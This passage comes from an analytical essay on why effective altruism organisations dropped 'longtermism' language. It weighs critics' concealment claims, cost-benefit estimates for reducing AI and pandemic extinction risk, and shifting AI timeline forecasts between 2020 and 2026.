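
Torres and Gleiberman also emphasize the movement's discussions about how to present itself. Members advised each other to win over eloquent, high-status people and avoid needless controversy, and the Centre for Effective Altruism wrote guidance on talking to journalists. Brennan replies that all social movements do such things.

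Gleiberman took her evidence from public websites and deliberately stayed out of private channels. She describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, which draws on her work, also says the movement's leaders planned their tactics in plain sight. That description considerably weakens the charge of secrecy. Scott Alexander and Neel Nanda, two writers on AI risk, also publicly posted their advice about which argument to use.

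Still, publishing something on the Effective Altruism Forum is different from telling the people it concerns. A donor who gives money to prevent catastrophes is unlikely to search there for the philosophy of the person choosing the grants. Gleiberman did once encounter something closer to secrecy. In October 2022 she asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey for about £15 million. It asked why she wanted to know and, once she had explained, stopped replying, so she got the title deeds from the land registry. The episode has no bearing on anyone's view of future generations, but it makes her distrust easier to understand.

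Advocates could also be doing something between hiding their motives and changing them. Philosophers call a moral view esoteric if following it sometimes means keeping it in the background. In the Georgetown Journal of Law & Public Policy, Sebo (2024) suggests that effective altruism is partly esoteric, because people who want to do the most good often do better by aiming at something nearer and more definite. A grantmaker could sincerely want to stop a catastrophe in the 2030s, and want this also for the sake of people a million years from now. If she mentions only the catastrophe, she is telling the truth but leaving out her main reason.

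People can also believe what they say and find it convenient. *Book Review*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a dispute in AI safety between incrementalists, who speak cautiously to keep the trust of governments and industry, and MIRI, which thinks the public wants to hear the danger put bluntly. According to the review, both sides "honestly believe their position", and both "coincidentally" think their own message is better public relations. When belief and convenience coincide in this way, a message's usefulness is not evidence that it is insincere.

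### Harms already happening

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how algorithms affect people, objects instead to how longtermists calculate. Its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), accepts that future people matter and accuses nobody of hiding their motives. It argues that if even a 1% chance of catastrophe affects virtually infinite future generations, nothing that affects only the present can compete with it, and that rights and dignity don't fit into the calculation at all. It concludes that longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

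Loi and colleagues want more attention given to algorithmic discrimination, the conditions of workers who train AI, and the spread of data centres. They mention their own research on elections in Germany and Switzerland, which found that AI systems' safeguards against misinformation did not reliably recognise and protect regional candidates. They also think extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies, whose profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. In their view, a company can fund safety research and look responsible without answering for the harm its products do now.

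Their argument against the calculation works less well on someone who counts only people alive today, because the calculation no longer includes an infinite future. But a 1% chance of killing eight billion people still comes to 80 million deaths on average, and anyone who accepts that 1% will usually still rank extinction above a biased hiring system. The critics are therefore right that a present-generation framing need not make present harms a higher priority. But longtermism isn't the only cause of the problem they describe, since even a small probability of extinction can produce the same ranking without it.

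They also attack the probability, writing that surveys about AI collect personal judgments, whereas the probability of a coin landing heads comes from repeated trials. That is true, but it gives no reason to replace 1% with zero or any other number. A better objection is that multiplying deaths by probabilities leaves out whether anyone can reduce the risk. A regulator may know how to make a hiring system fairer, but it is far less clear how much another million dollars would reduce the chance of extinction.

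Gleiberman raises a related worry, taken from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, that some writers begin with a speculative "if" and slide into an urgent "then", so that an imagined future pushes existing problems off the agenda. Her example is Bostrom's 2003 claim that machines more intelligent than people might appear within fifty years and deserved serious attention. That example is less convincing now. Loi and colleagues themselves quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as confident that his company knows how to build AGI. Altman has an obvious interest in saying so, but the possibility hardly depends on a philosopher's thought experiment any more.

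Brennan thinks the whole dispute is about facts. People who believe AI might drive us extinct in 30 years will worry about AI, people who don't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This goes too far, since a small enough risk justifies the spending only if future generations count. Values also matter for present harms, since two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about how much weight to give discrimination against living people compared with a small chance that everyone dies.

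The two sides are closer on whether reducing present harms also helps protect future generations. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations can weaken democracy, making it harder for countries to cooperate against existential threats, though they admit that this needs more research. Brennan also thinks that what is good for humanity in the short run tends to be good for it in the long run, and gives the example that political instability makes an AI race more likely. If they are right, even a strict longtermist should devote some resources to reducing present harms.

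No organisation could satisfy all of these critics, because each wants a different change of priorities. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Loi and colleagues want governments to hold companies to account for the systems they already sell, while Techdirt dismisses the fear of AI as "doomerism". A grant that answers one critic's objection could easily confirm another's suspicions.

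### What each complaint predicts

| Complaint | Money | Agendas | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders hide their real motives | Some grants make sense only for the sake of the far future, but funders describe them in other terms | When the interests of living and future people conflict, organisations side with future people | Leaders rank the far future higher in anonymous surveys than in public |
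| Priorities are the same as before | AI, pandemics and nuclear war get similar shares before and after the renaming | The same projects continue under new headings | No prediction |
| "Near-term" leaves out present harms | Very little goes to work on bias, surveillance or data theft | "Near-term" programmes deal with loss of control, engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks | Staff rank ongoing harms low even when they count only people alive today |

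The charge that priorities have not changed is the easiest to test, because many grants are public. It is also the least damaging, since Townsend and others have already admitted much of it. Large new grants for work on discrimination or surveillance would be evidence against the complaint about present harms, though perhaps not if the funder justified them mainly as a way to prevent extinction.

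Concealment is much harder to test, because anyone who thinks the danger is large and close could make most AI safety grants whether or not they care about the far future. A hidden motive could show only in grants that make no sense without that concern, such as money to help survivors rebuild after a disaster that kills most people alive today.

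## The reply that the same work is justified by people alive today

Well before most of the renamings, several people who worked on AI risk had argued that nobody needs longtermism to support AI safety. If AI is fairly likely to cause a catastrophe within a few decades, most of the victims will be people alive now, and anyone who cares about those people has reason enough to pay for prevention. Future generations are a further reason, but one that many people reject. Longtermists and people who care only about the living therefore support the same work. On this view, an organisation that stops mentioning future generations isn't hiding anything, because its case didn't depend on them.

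### The argument from Shulman to Zabel

Carl Shulman, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, based his version on government accounting in *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. US agencies were already willing to spend up to $4 million to save a citizen's life. At that price, the death of every American would be a loss of about $1,300 trillion, and reducing the risk by one in a thousand would be worth $1.3 trillion. By this reasoning, even a remote danger can justify some spending. 80,000 Hours quotes his example of an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. He put the chance of such a strike at about one in a million per century. If losing civilisation were only as bad as losing a year of the world's output, roughly $100 trillion, removing that risk for a century would be worth about $100 million.

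In *Post 45* (2022), Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had just joined the AI company Anthropic, turned the argument into advice for recruiters. He thought they needed to claim only that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. He considered moral philosophy "an unnecessary distraction" in introductory material.

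Nanda himself doubts total utilitarianism, has some sympathy for person-affecting views, and gives people alive now much more weight than people in the distant future. He wrote that these disagreements with longtermists had "basically no important implications for my actions". He is only one person, but his example shows that someone can disagree with longtermism and still work on AI safety.

Nanda's post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, and a reader there objected that his pitch left out much of the reasoning that makes extinction the best problem to work on. Nanda called this a fair criticism and replied that most people who write introductory pitches are longtermists and already design them to bring in more workers. This reply is unlikely to reassure anyone who suspects recruiters of picking whichever reason works best.

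Two months after Nanda, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was blunter in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He told readers under about 50 that AI "might kill you and everyone you know". He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance that AI able to transform society would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. He thought that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism "should say so", but he preferred to talk to everyone else about the risk of dying. The critics mostly suspect funders and recruiters, though, and Alexander didn't say whether those groups should be equally open.

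Alexander also looked for cases in which the two outlooks disagree, and found few that matter in practice. In one, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A donor who counts only the living is indifferent, while a longtermist prefers the chance of preventing the war. Alexander admitted that nobody is ever offered the first option, which he invented to make the two equal in value.

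In her memo that July, Zabel said that neither effective altruism nor longtermism was still a "crux" for her priorities, meaning a belief that would change them if she gave it up. She imagined longtermists waking up without their memories and hearing for the first time that existential risks might be imminent. She thought they would be more likely to tell people that "you and your loved ones might literally die" than to recruit them by first teaching them a demanding philosophy.

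Zabel's claim is about the present, and she allowed that the philosophy was more likely to have been decisive in the past, when the danger seemed less likely to come soon. *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, a later forum post, restates her argument. One commenter on it found it hard to explain Open Philanthropy's work on AI and biosecurity without the influence of writing about longtermism. A programme may therefore exist because of longtermism even if it can now be justified without it.

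### Why MacAskill preferred to lead with longtermism

MacAskill answered Alexander in a comment while he was promoting *What We Owe the Future*. He wrote that he got nervous about any plan that didn't promote "what we fundamentally believe or care about", because goals last longer than the means of reaching them. He argued that if AI progress slows and the near-term danger fades, a longtermist will look for the next best way to help the future, but people who joined out of fear of extinction may turn to anything. They may notice how much AI could do for people alive today, decide that the risk is small by comparison, and try to speed up AI. They may also neglect futures in which humanity keeps control of AI but uses it to make bad values permanent, which MacAskill thought accounted for a large share of what could be lost.

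Asked whether the two outlooks agree about what to do, he wrote "maybe", but added that he personally didn't think so. He called any agreement "a very fragile state of affairs" that new money or new evidence could end. But he believed that a sane world would do far more about catastrophic risk even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years.

MacAskill also doubted that extinction was the better pitch. He cited tests by Rethink Priorities in which "global catastrophic risk", the phrase Open Philanthropy adopted the following year, did better than "existential risk". A reader looked for the tests on Rethink Priorities' website and couldn't find them.

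Nanda replied that people must accept that AI is dangerous before they will work on AI risk, and that once they accept this, longtermism makes little difference, so teaching it first only adds a step. He also worried that people who believed the warnings about AI would stay away if they thought they had to care about 10³⁰ future people.

When Zabel published her memo, a commenter called OllieBase raised a version of MacAskill's objection. OllieBase imagined that effective altruists in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people to give to effective charities, in which case the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI. Another commenter, Jelle Donders, shared MacAskill's worry about recruits who care only about existential risk. Both objections concern what recruits will do if circumstances change, so neither gives people who care only about those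 alive today a reason to ignore AI now.

### What a percentage point is worth

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million of them in expectation. That figure is an average, because the project has a 1% chance of saving everyone and a 99% chance of making no difference.

Whether AI safety is a cheap way to save those lives depends on what else the money could do. At Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $4,000 per life, saving 82 million lives with bednets would cost $328 billion. A donor who counts only living people should therefore prefer AI safety to bednets if it can reduce the risk by a percentage point for less than that. Alexander reached almost the same threshold on a smaller scale. He reckoned that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse was worth about 7,000 lives, which charities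 could save for $30 million. He thought that anyone with $30 million could probably buy a much better chance than that.

Governments routinely pay far more than $4,000 to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter written for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley therefore apply the test US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They ask whether the United States should pay for a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and assume that Americans are as likely to die in one as anyone else.

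Shulman and Thornley take their estimate of the risk mostly from Ord, who put the chance over a century at 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk over the century. If that risk is constant, it comes to 1.85% per decade. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of about nine billion people, each American has about a 1% chance of being killed this way in the next ten years. Shulman and Thornley note that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

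Shulman and Thornley then need a price for a life. Agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of catastrophe over the decade | Their assumption | 0.1 percentage points |
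| Fall in each American's risk of death | × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved in expectation | × 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years | ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today | × 80% | $517 billion |
| Cost of the package | Their upper estimate | $400 billion |

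The package passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and, in the last step, the unborn. Most of the inputs are cautious. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest discount rate that agencies have to use. The benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost, with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate, and a fall in risk of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic.

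The weak point is the estimate of how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley defend a reduction of 0.1 percentage points by imagining an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is a judgement. If the true figure is below about 0.08 points, the package's benefits to living Americans no longer justify its cost. Their preferred figure of 0.5 points would mean removing more than a quarter of the total risk they estimate for the decade.

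AI also makes up very little of the package. Shulman and Thornley itemise costs of about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance and nearly all the rest is for measures against pandemics. If we apply their inputs to the AI spending alone, it has to lower the risk by about 0.002 percentage points to be worth $10 billion to living Americans. That is about 0.2% of the danger from AI in a decade on Ord's estimate. On Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low estimate of 0.1% a century, it is about a fifth of the danger in the same decade, which is a lot to expect from $10 billion.

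Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers AI alone. In his model, Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, finds that the best share of national income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a value of life equal to 180 years of an average American's consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so the country should spend almost 2% of its income on making AI safer.

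In Jones's main case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income every year for a decade. If his other inputs stay the same, the best amount falls to 8.3% when the risk is half as large, and to nothing when the risk is below about 0.24%. Jones says that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the means of reducing it are poor. In a conference discussion of the paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called it "admirably bold" but saw huge uncertainty about its inputs.

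### The comparison with malaria charities

A project can be good value for a government and still do less for living people than the best charities. In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important*, Thornley made this point against the "not a crux" argument, writing that concern for future people is a crux for reducing existential risk. On the more optimistic of his calculations with Shulman, that work saves a living person for about $9,000, which would save about two people from malaria.

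Another commenter thought this was clearly wrong. If it took a second Manhattan Project, at $26 billion in today's money, to cut the risk by one percentage point, saving the life of someone alive today would cost only $325 in expectation, far less than through any malaria charity.

The assumptions in this debate are easier to compare if every catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people alive.

| Assumption | Cost of one percentage point | Cost per living person saved |
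|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.1 points for $400 billion | $4 trillion | $48,800 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, 0.001 points for $1 billion | $1 trillion | $12,200 |
| Shulman and Thornley, 0.5 points for $400 billion | $800 billion | $9,800 |
| A second Manhattan Project | $26 billion | $320 |

All of these costs are far below the $7 million that a US agency might pay, but only the last is below the $4,000 for bednets. The costs differ because people have made different guesses about how much safety a given sum can buy. Thornley conceded that any such calculation "has to be a little vibes-based", since there is little evidence to guide those guesses. The first and third rows also describe a package made up mostly of pandemic measures, and the best AI projects may do much better than the average.

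This weakens the convergence argument on the point critics criticize most. Philanthropists paid for much of AI safety and could have bought bednets instead. Saving people alive today is enough to justify choosing AI safety for a donor who thinks lowering the risk by a percentage point costs $26 billion, but not for one who thinks it costs $800 billion, who presumably has some other reason, such as future generations. We can't tell which reason moved a donor without knowing what they expected the money to achieve.

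### Doubts about the probabilities

The argument from people alive today depends on reliable estimates of the risk. One commenter on Alexander's post, who had worked on these risks for years, said that the arguments for a high probability are usually brittle and that equally brittle arguments for a low one are easy to construct. The commenter's own estimate came mostly from a feeling acquired over those years, so others could accept it only as "an argument from testimony". The commenter added that a longtermist should still consider a one-in-a-thousand risk over the next 30 years extremely important, but someone who discounts the future by 5% a year might not.

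Shulman and Thornley acknowledge some of this, including that slight changes in the wording of an earlier survey changed AI researchers' answers implausibly, and that the worst of the danger may come after the decade they consider. They reply that their estimates don't have to be accurate as long as the risks exceed some low value. They have a better reply for pandemics, which, unlike AI catastrophes, have a historical record from which to estimate a rate. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures cost.

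David Thorstad, a philosopher who co-edited *Essays on Longtermism*, has criticized the case for reducing existential risk in several ways. In "Against the singularity hypothesis", he disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an explosive rate, which is one route to a high estimate of the danger. In "High risk, low reward", he argues that if humanity faces a high risk in every century, surviving this one gains little, because extinction will probably follow soon anyway. This second argument is a serious problem for a case that relies on trillions of future people, but not for one based on people alive today, who are in more danger if the risk is higher.

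### Where longtermists would ask for more

Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the two outlooks can conflict. Someone who considers the loss of future generations an overwhelming moral disaster should be willing to impose enormous burdens on people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk. A government that believed this might raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay researchers to abandon technologies that pose only a very small danger. Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept such a policy. A strong longtermist would want to spend more than their cost-benefit test allows.

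They also think that going past the limit would achieve little, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the overall risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system has already halved the second chance, the same research cuts it by only a quarter of a point. Once governments had bought everything that passes the test, the remaining measures would be less useful as well as more expensive.

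The largest exception is what Shulman and Thornley call "pure longtermist goods", which do little for people alive today. Their main example is refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild civilisation. They suggest that longtermists should persuade citizens to pay for these voluntarily, and calculate that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. But they oppose lobbying governments, even in private, for anything beyond what cost-benefit analysis and citizens' own generosity support. Longtermists who followed that rule would have no secret programme for governments. The rule covers only politics, however, so a foundation could spend its own money well beyond that limit. Their 2024 working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to one such foundation, Open Philanthropy.

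Several commenters on Alexander's post thought the two outlooks also differ over which projects to choose. One found it suspicious that caring about an enormous additional group of people should leave one's priorities unchanged. Another pointed out that longtermists want to reduce existential risk permanently, whereas people worried about their own lifetimes need it to stay low only for a few decades. The first goal might require lasting international institutions, and the second quick fixes to particular dangers. Longtermists also care much more about the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. Zabel accepted that reducing existential risk could one day conflict with her other goals, for instance if the wellbeing of digital minds came to seem more important than preventing AI from escaping human control.

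These choices arise within AI safety as well as between causes. Shulman and Thornley treat research and governance as a single item of up to $10 billion, and their test does not rank AI projects against one another. Max Nadeau raised this issue about *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, and its writer conceded that longtermism clearly matters to how Open Philanthropy weighs work on existential risk against work on lesser catastrophes. So a funder concerned with people alive today and one concerned with the far future could agree that AI safety deserves the money and still disagree about which grants to make.

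## The view that shorter AI timelines changed the language

The convergence argument implies that nobody ever needed future generations to justify AI safety. A second reply to the critics is that the far future may have been the main reason in 2020, when most forecasters expected transformative AI around the middle of the century, but the danger now looks much closer. On this view, an organisation could care about future people as much as before and still have good reason to stop citing them first.

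Zabel gave this reason most clearly in her reply to Barnes, where she wrote that shorter timelines had "moved me substantially in terms of the amount I favor the term 'GCR'" over "longtermism". In her memo, she had also complained that "longtermism" suggests sustainability and far-off concerns, which she called "pretty misleading if we're worried about imminent transformative tech".

### What an earlier date does to the risk

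Suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrives. If it has a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, people alive today face a 1% risk of dying this way in that decade. If the chance of arrival rises to 50%, the risk rises to 5%. With 8.2 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 82 million to 410 million without any change in people's ethics.

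| | 10% chance of arrival within ten years | 50% chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 10% | 10% |
| Risk to living people over the decade | 1% | 5% |
| Expected deaths | 82 million | 410 million |
| Cost per living person saved, if $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk | $12,200 | $2,400 |

The last row shows how a forecast alone could change a donor's priorities. It assumes that $1 billion removes a thousandth of the risk, which is a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume. A donor who accepts that estimate and counts only living people should prefer bednets, which save a life for $4,000, when the chance of arrival is 10%, and AI safety when the chance is 50%.

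Shorter timelines change a longtermist's calculation much less. If transformative AI is certain to arrive eventually, the total risk, and with it the chance of losing everyone who might have lived later, is 10% in both columns. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the argument based on people alive today but leave the argument based on future generations roughly unchanged. Someone who accepts both arguments would naturally start to mention people alive today more often.

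The example simplifies by keeping the 10% fixed. An early arrival would give researchers less time to prepare, which might make a catastrophe more likely, and give donors less time to spend money usefully. A higher risk would tend to lower the cost of saving a life, while having less time to spend would tend to raise it.

Some people had already made rough estimates of this kind by 2023. Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project told Barnes that when his organisation's staff made theirs, preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even when they counted only the next ten years. He added that this holds only for donors comfortable with very wide uncertainty.

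### Forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast came from its researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive, and her 169-page answer was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, summarises her method. She estimated how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and then when that would become cheap enough for someone to try.

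In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025). *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) gives Cotra's 2020 estimates as about a 15% chance by 2036 and an even chance by about 2050. By August 2022 she had raised the first figure to 35% and moved the median to about 2040. If we keep the 10% chance of catastrophe, the three estimates for 2036 imply a risk to people alive of at least 1% in 2016, 1.5% in 2020 and 3.5% in 2022.

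The most important reason Cotra gave for revising her forecast was that she had changed her mind about what AI would need to do. She had been imagining a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research, but she now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and automated researchers made that work ten times faster, it would take one year. So her forecast changed partly because of a better argument, and she described the change as gradual.

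Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader suggested adding to the title that Ajeya saw a 15% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2030, in case people thought they were safe until 2040. The reader was right that the median date of 2040 can mislead, since much of the danger to people alive today comes before it.

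Forecasts outside Open Philanthropy also moved earlier during the renamings. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2022, their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047.

In 2025 some forecasters lengthened their timelines. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt concluded that timelines of under three years were about half as likely as he had thought. Over the year, he moved his median date for the full automation of AI research from about January 2032 to January 2034.

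The mood changed again that December. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says he was finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened when programmers discovered that a new model could do substantial projects alone. He notes that opinion about AI has swung wildly since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. The index of AI abilities he trusts most rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and two to three times faster from September 2024 on.

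In April 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved up their predicted dates for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again.

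Not everyone agreed that AI timelines were short. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI", a system that can pass a short list of tests, moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that his median for transformative AI was 2038. He thought it unlikely to arrive within nine months but couldn't rule that out.

These forecasts concern different milestones, so they should not be read as a single series. An automated coder could exist years before AI that transforms society. Still, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* places the current debate between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and describes Cotra's original date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. The 50% in the worked example is therefore contested. It is a little higher than Ord's median implies, and far above the chance of just over 20% within ten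 years implied by Cotra's 2022 numbers.

### Whether the names followed the forecasts

| When | Forecasts | What organisations did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Cotra: 15% by 2036, median about 2050 | Open Philanthropy kept the word "longtermist" |
| July–August 2022 | Stein-Perlman reported Cotra's new median of 2040 | Zabel wrote her memo; Longview and Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund |
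| 2023 | AI Impacts: median moved from 2060 to 2047 | Most of the renamings |
| 2025 | Greenblatt: median moved from 2032 to 2034 | Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme and itself |
| 2026 | AI Futures Project: medians moved earlier by more than a year; Metaculus: median moved later | Longview decided to close the renamed Longtermism Fund |

The order of events in 2022 fits the timelines view fairly well. Zabel wrote her memo in July, within weeks of Cotra's update, and both worked at Open Philanthropy. So at least one influential person there wanted different language before ChatGPT, released at the end of November, persuaded much of the public that AI was advancing quickly.

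Besides timelines, Zabel listed several other changes that made it easier to talk directly about existential risk. More credible people had made the case for worrying about AI. COVID-19 had made man-made pandemics easier to imagine, and respected institutions had coped badly with it. She also thought, more tentatively, that Brexit, Donald Trump's presidency and the war in Ukraine had made sudden upheavals seem normal. When she published the memo in 2023, she added a note saying that progress in AI now seemed to her a stronger consideration than the rest, so her reasoning shifted towards timelines after she had already reached her conclusion.

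The Longtermism Fund is harder for this view to explain, because Longview and Giving What We Can launched it in the same month that Cotra published her shorter timelines. If earlier dates made the word "longtermism" misleading, it was already becoming misleading at the launch. The two organizations may not have been following the forecasts closely, but then the forecasts are less likely to explain the later change.

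It is also too strong to say that danger literally "moved into" present lifetimes, because most people under 40 in 2020 could already expect to be alive in 2050, the date of Cotra's original median. Someone who was 30 in 2020 would be only 60. After 2020, more of the danger fell within the next ten or fifteen years, when older people would also be alive and governments might feel they had to act.

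The forecasts of 2025 and 2026 provide another test of this view, because they moved in both directions and the language didn't shift with them. Open Philanthropy didn't bring back "longtermism" when some forecasts lengthened in 2025, and nobody adopted a new term when the AI Futures and Metaculus forecasts diverged. The only renamings in that period were two by Open Philanthropy, which it explained mainly by how the public and other donors saw it.

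A forecast delay from 2032 to 2034 is weaker evidence against the timelines view than it may seem, because it doesn't put the danger back in the distant future and so gives nobody a reason to restore the old word. Only a return to dates around 2060 or later would do that. News coverage can also exaggerate small changes. The AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in articles about its revised forecasts, including a Guardian story with a headline about a leading expert delaying AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

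Public language may also lag behind private belief. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but feared that saying so would attract people who would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory, and the commenter wouldn't name the speakers. If it is accurate, some people near the funder had a reason unrelated to future generations to avoid talking about near-term AI.

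### Whether shorter timelines should have changed the grants

Yudkowsky had written the post to challenge Open Philanthropy's past judgement. He believed it had based its funding on two mistaken views: that AI was probably 30 years away and that the chance of utter ruin was under 10%. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner or thought ruin more likely had controlled substantial funding before ChatGPT.

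Another commenter, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that Open Philanthropy's views in 2020 amounted to roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But the commenter doubted that the timelines made much difference to its technical grants. The commenter reasoned that people nearly always prefer to prepare for an early arrival, because they have more influence over the near future. Open Philanthropy had seen a non-trivial chance of such AI within two decades and had put a lot of effort into that possibility.

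If this is right, it helps explain how an organisation could change its language and keep its grants without deceiving anyone. Grantmakers had already chosen work that would be useful if AI came soon. When that became more likely, they had a better reason for the work and changed their description of it to match. The critics' second complaint, that priorities stayed the same, would then be true but fairly harmless.

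However, if much of the work in 2020 was already a bet on AI arriving within two decades, recruiters could have said so at the time. Many talked about people in the distant future instead. In her reply to Barnes, Zabel attributed the older terms to "path-dependent reasons". People had come to AI through effective altruism and longtermism, so they kept using the words they had learned there.

Berger's account of 2024 also suggests that timelines should have changed some grants sooner. He regrets that Open Philanthropy spent too slowly on technical safety research, partly because it didn't recognise quickly enough that progress in AI was making such research more useful. With timelines apparently shorter, he considered it an open question whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster, which is a question of priorities rather than wording.

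### FTX and the reputation of longtermism

FTX collapsed on 11 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days later. This makes it very hard to separate the two main explanations for the renamings of 2023. Anyone who dropped "longtermism" that year could have been responding to the scandal, to the sudden advance in AI, or to both.

The FTX scandal gave organisations an obvious reason to avoid the word "longtermism". Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and MacAskill had advised his Future Fund. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and the Longtermism Fund had changed its name by the end of that month. None of the organisations gave FTX's reputation as a reason, though few would say so even if it were one.

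Zabel's memo shows that the idea of changing the language is older than the FTX scandal, but the scandal may have made people more willing to listen to the argument for it. She waited almost a year to publish the memo, and other organisations acted only after she did.

Embarrassment over Bankman-Fried doesn't easily explain the change in language on its own. His name was attached to effective altruism at least as closely as to longtermism, yet Open Philanthropy still had a programme called Effective Altruism (Global Health and Wellbeing) when Berger reviewed its work in March 2025. It had dropped "effective altruism" from the name of the team that recruits for work on catastrophic risk, but evidently didn't think the phrase too damaged to use elsewhere.

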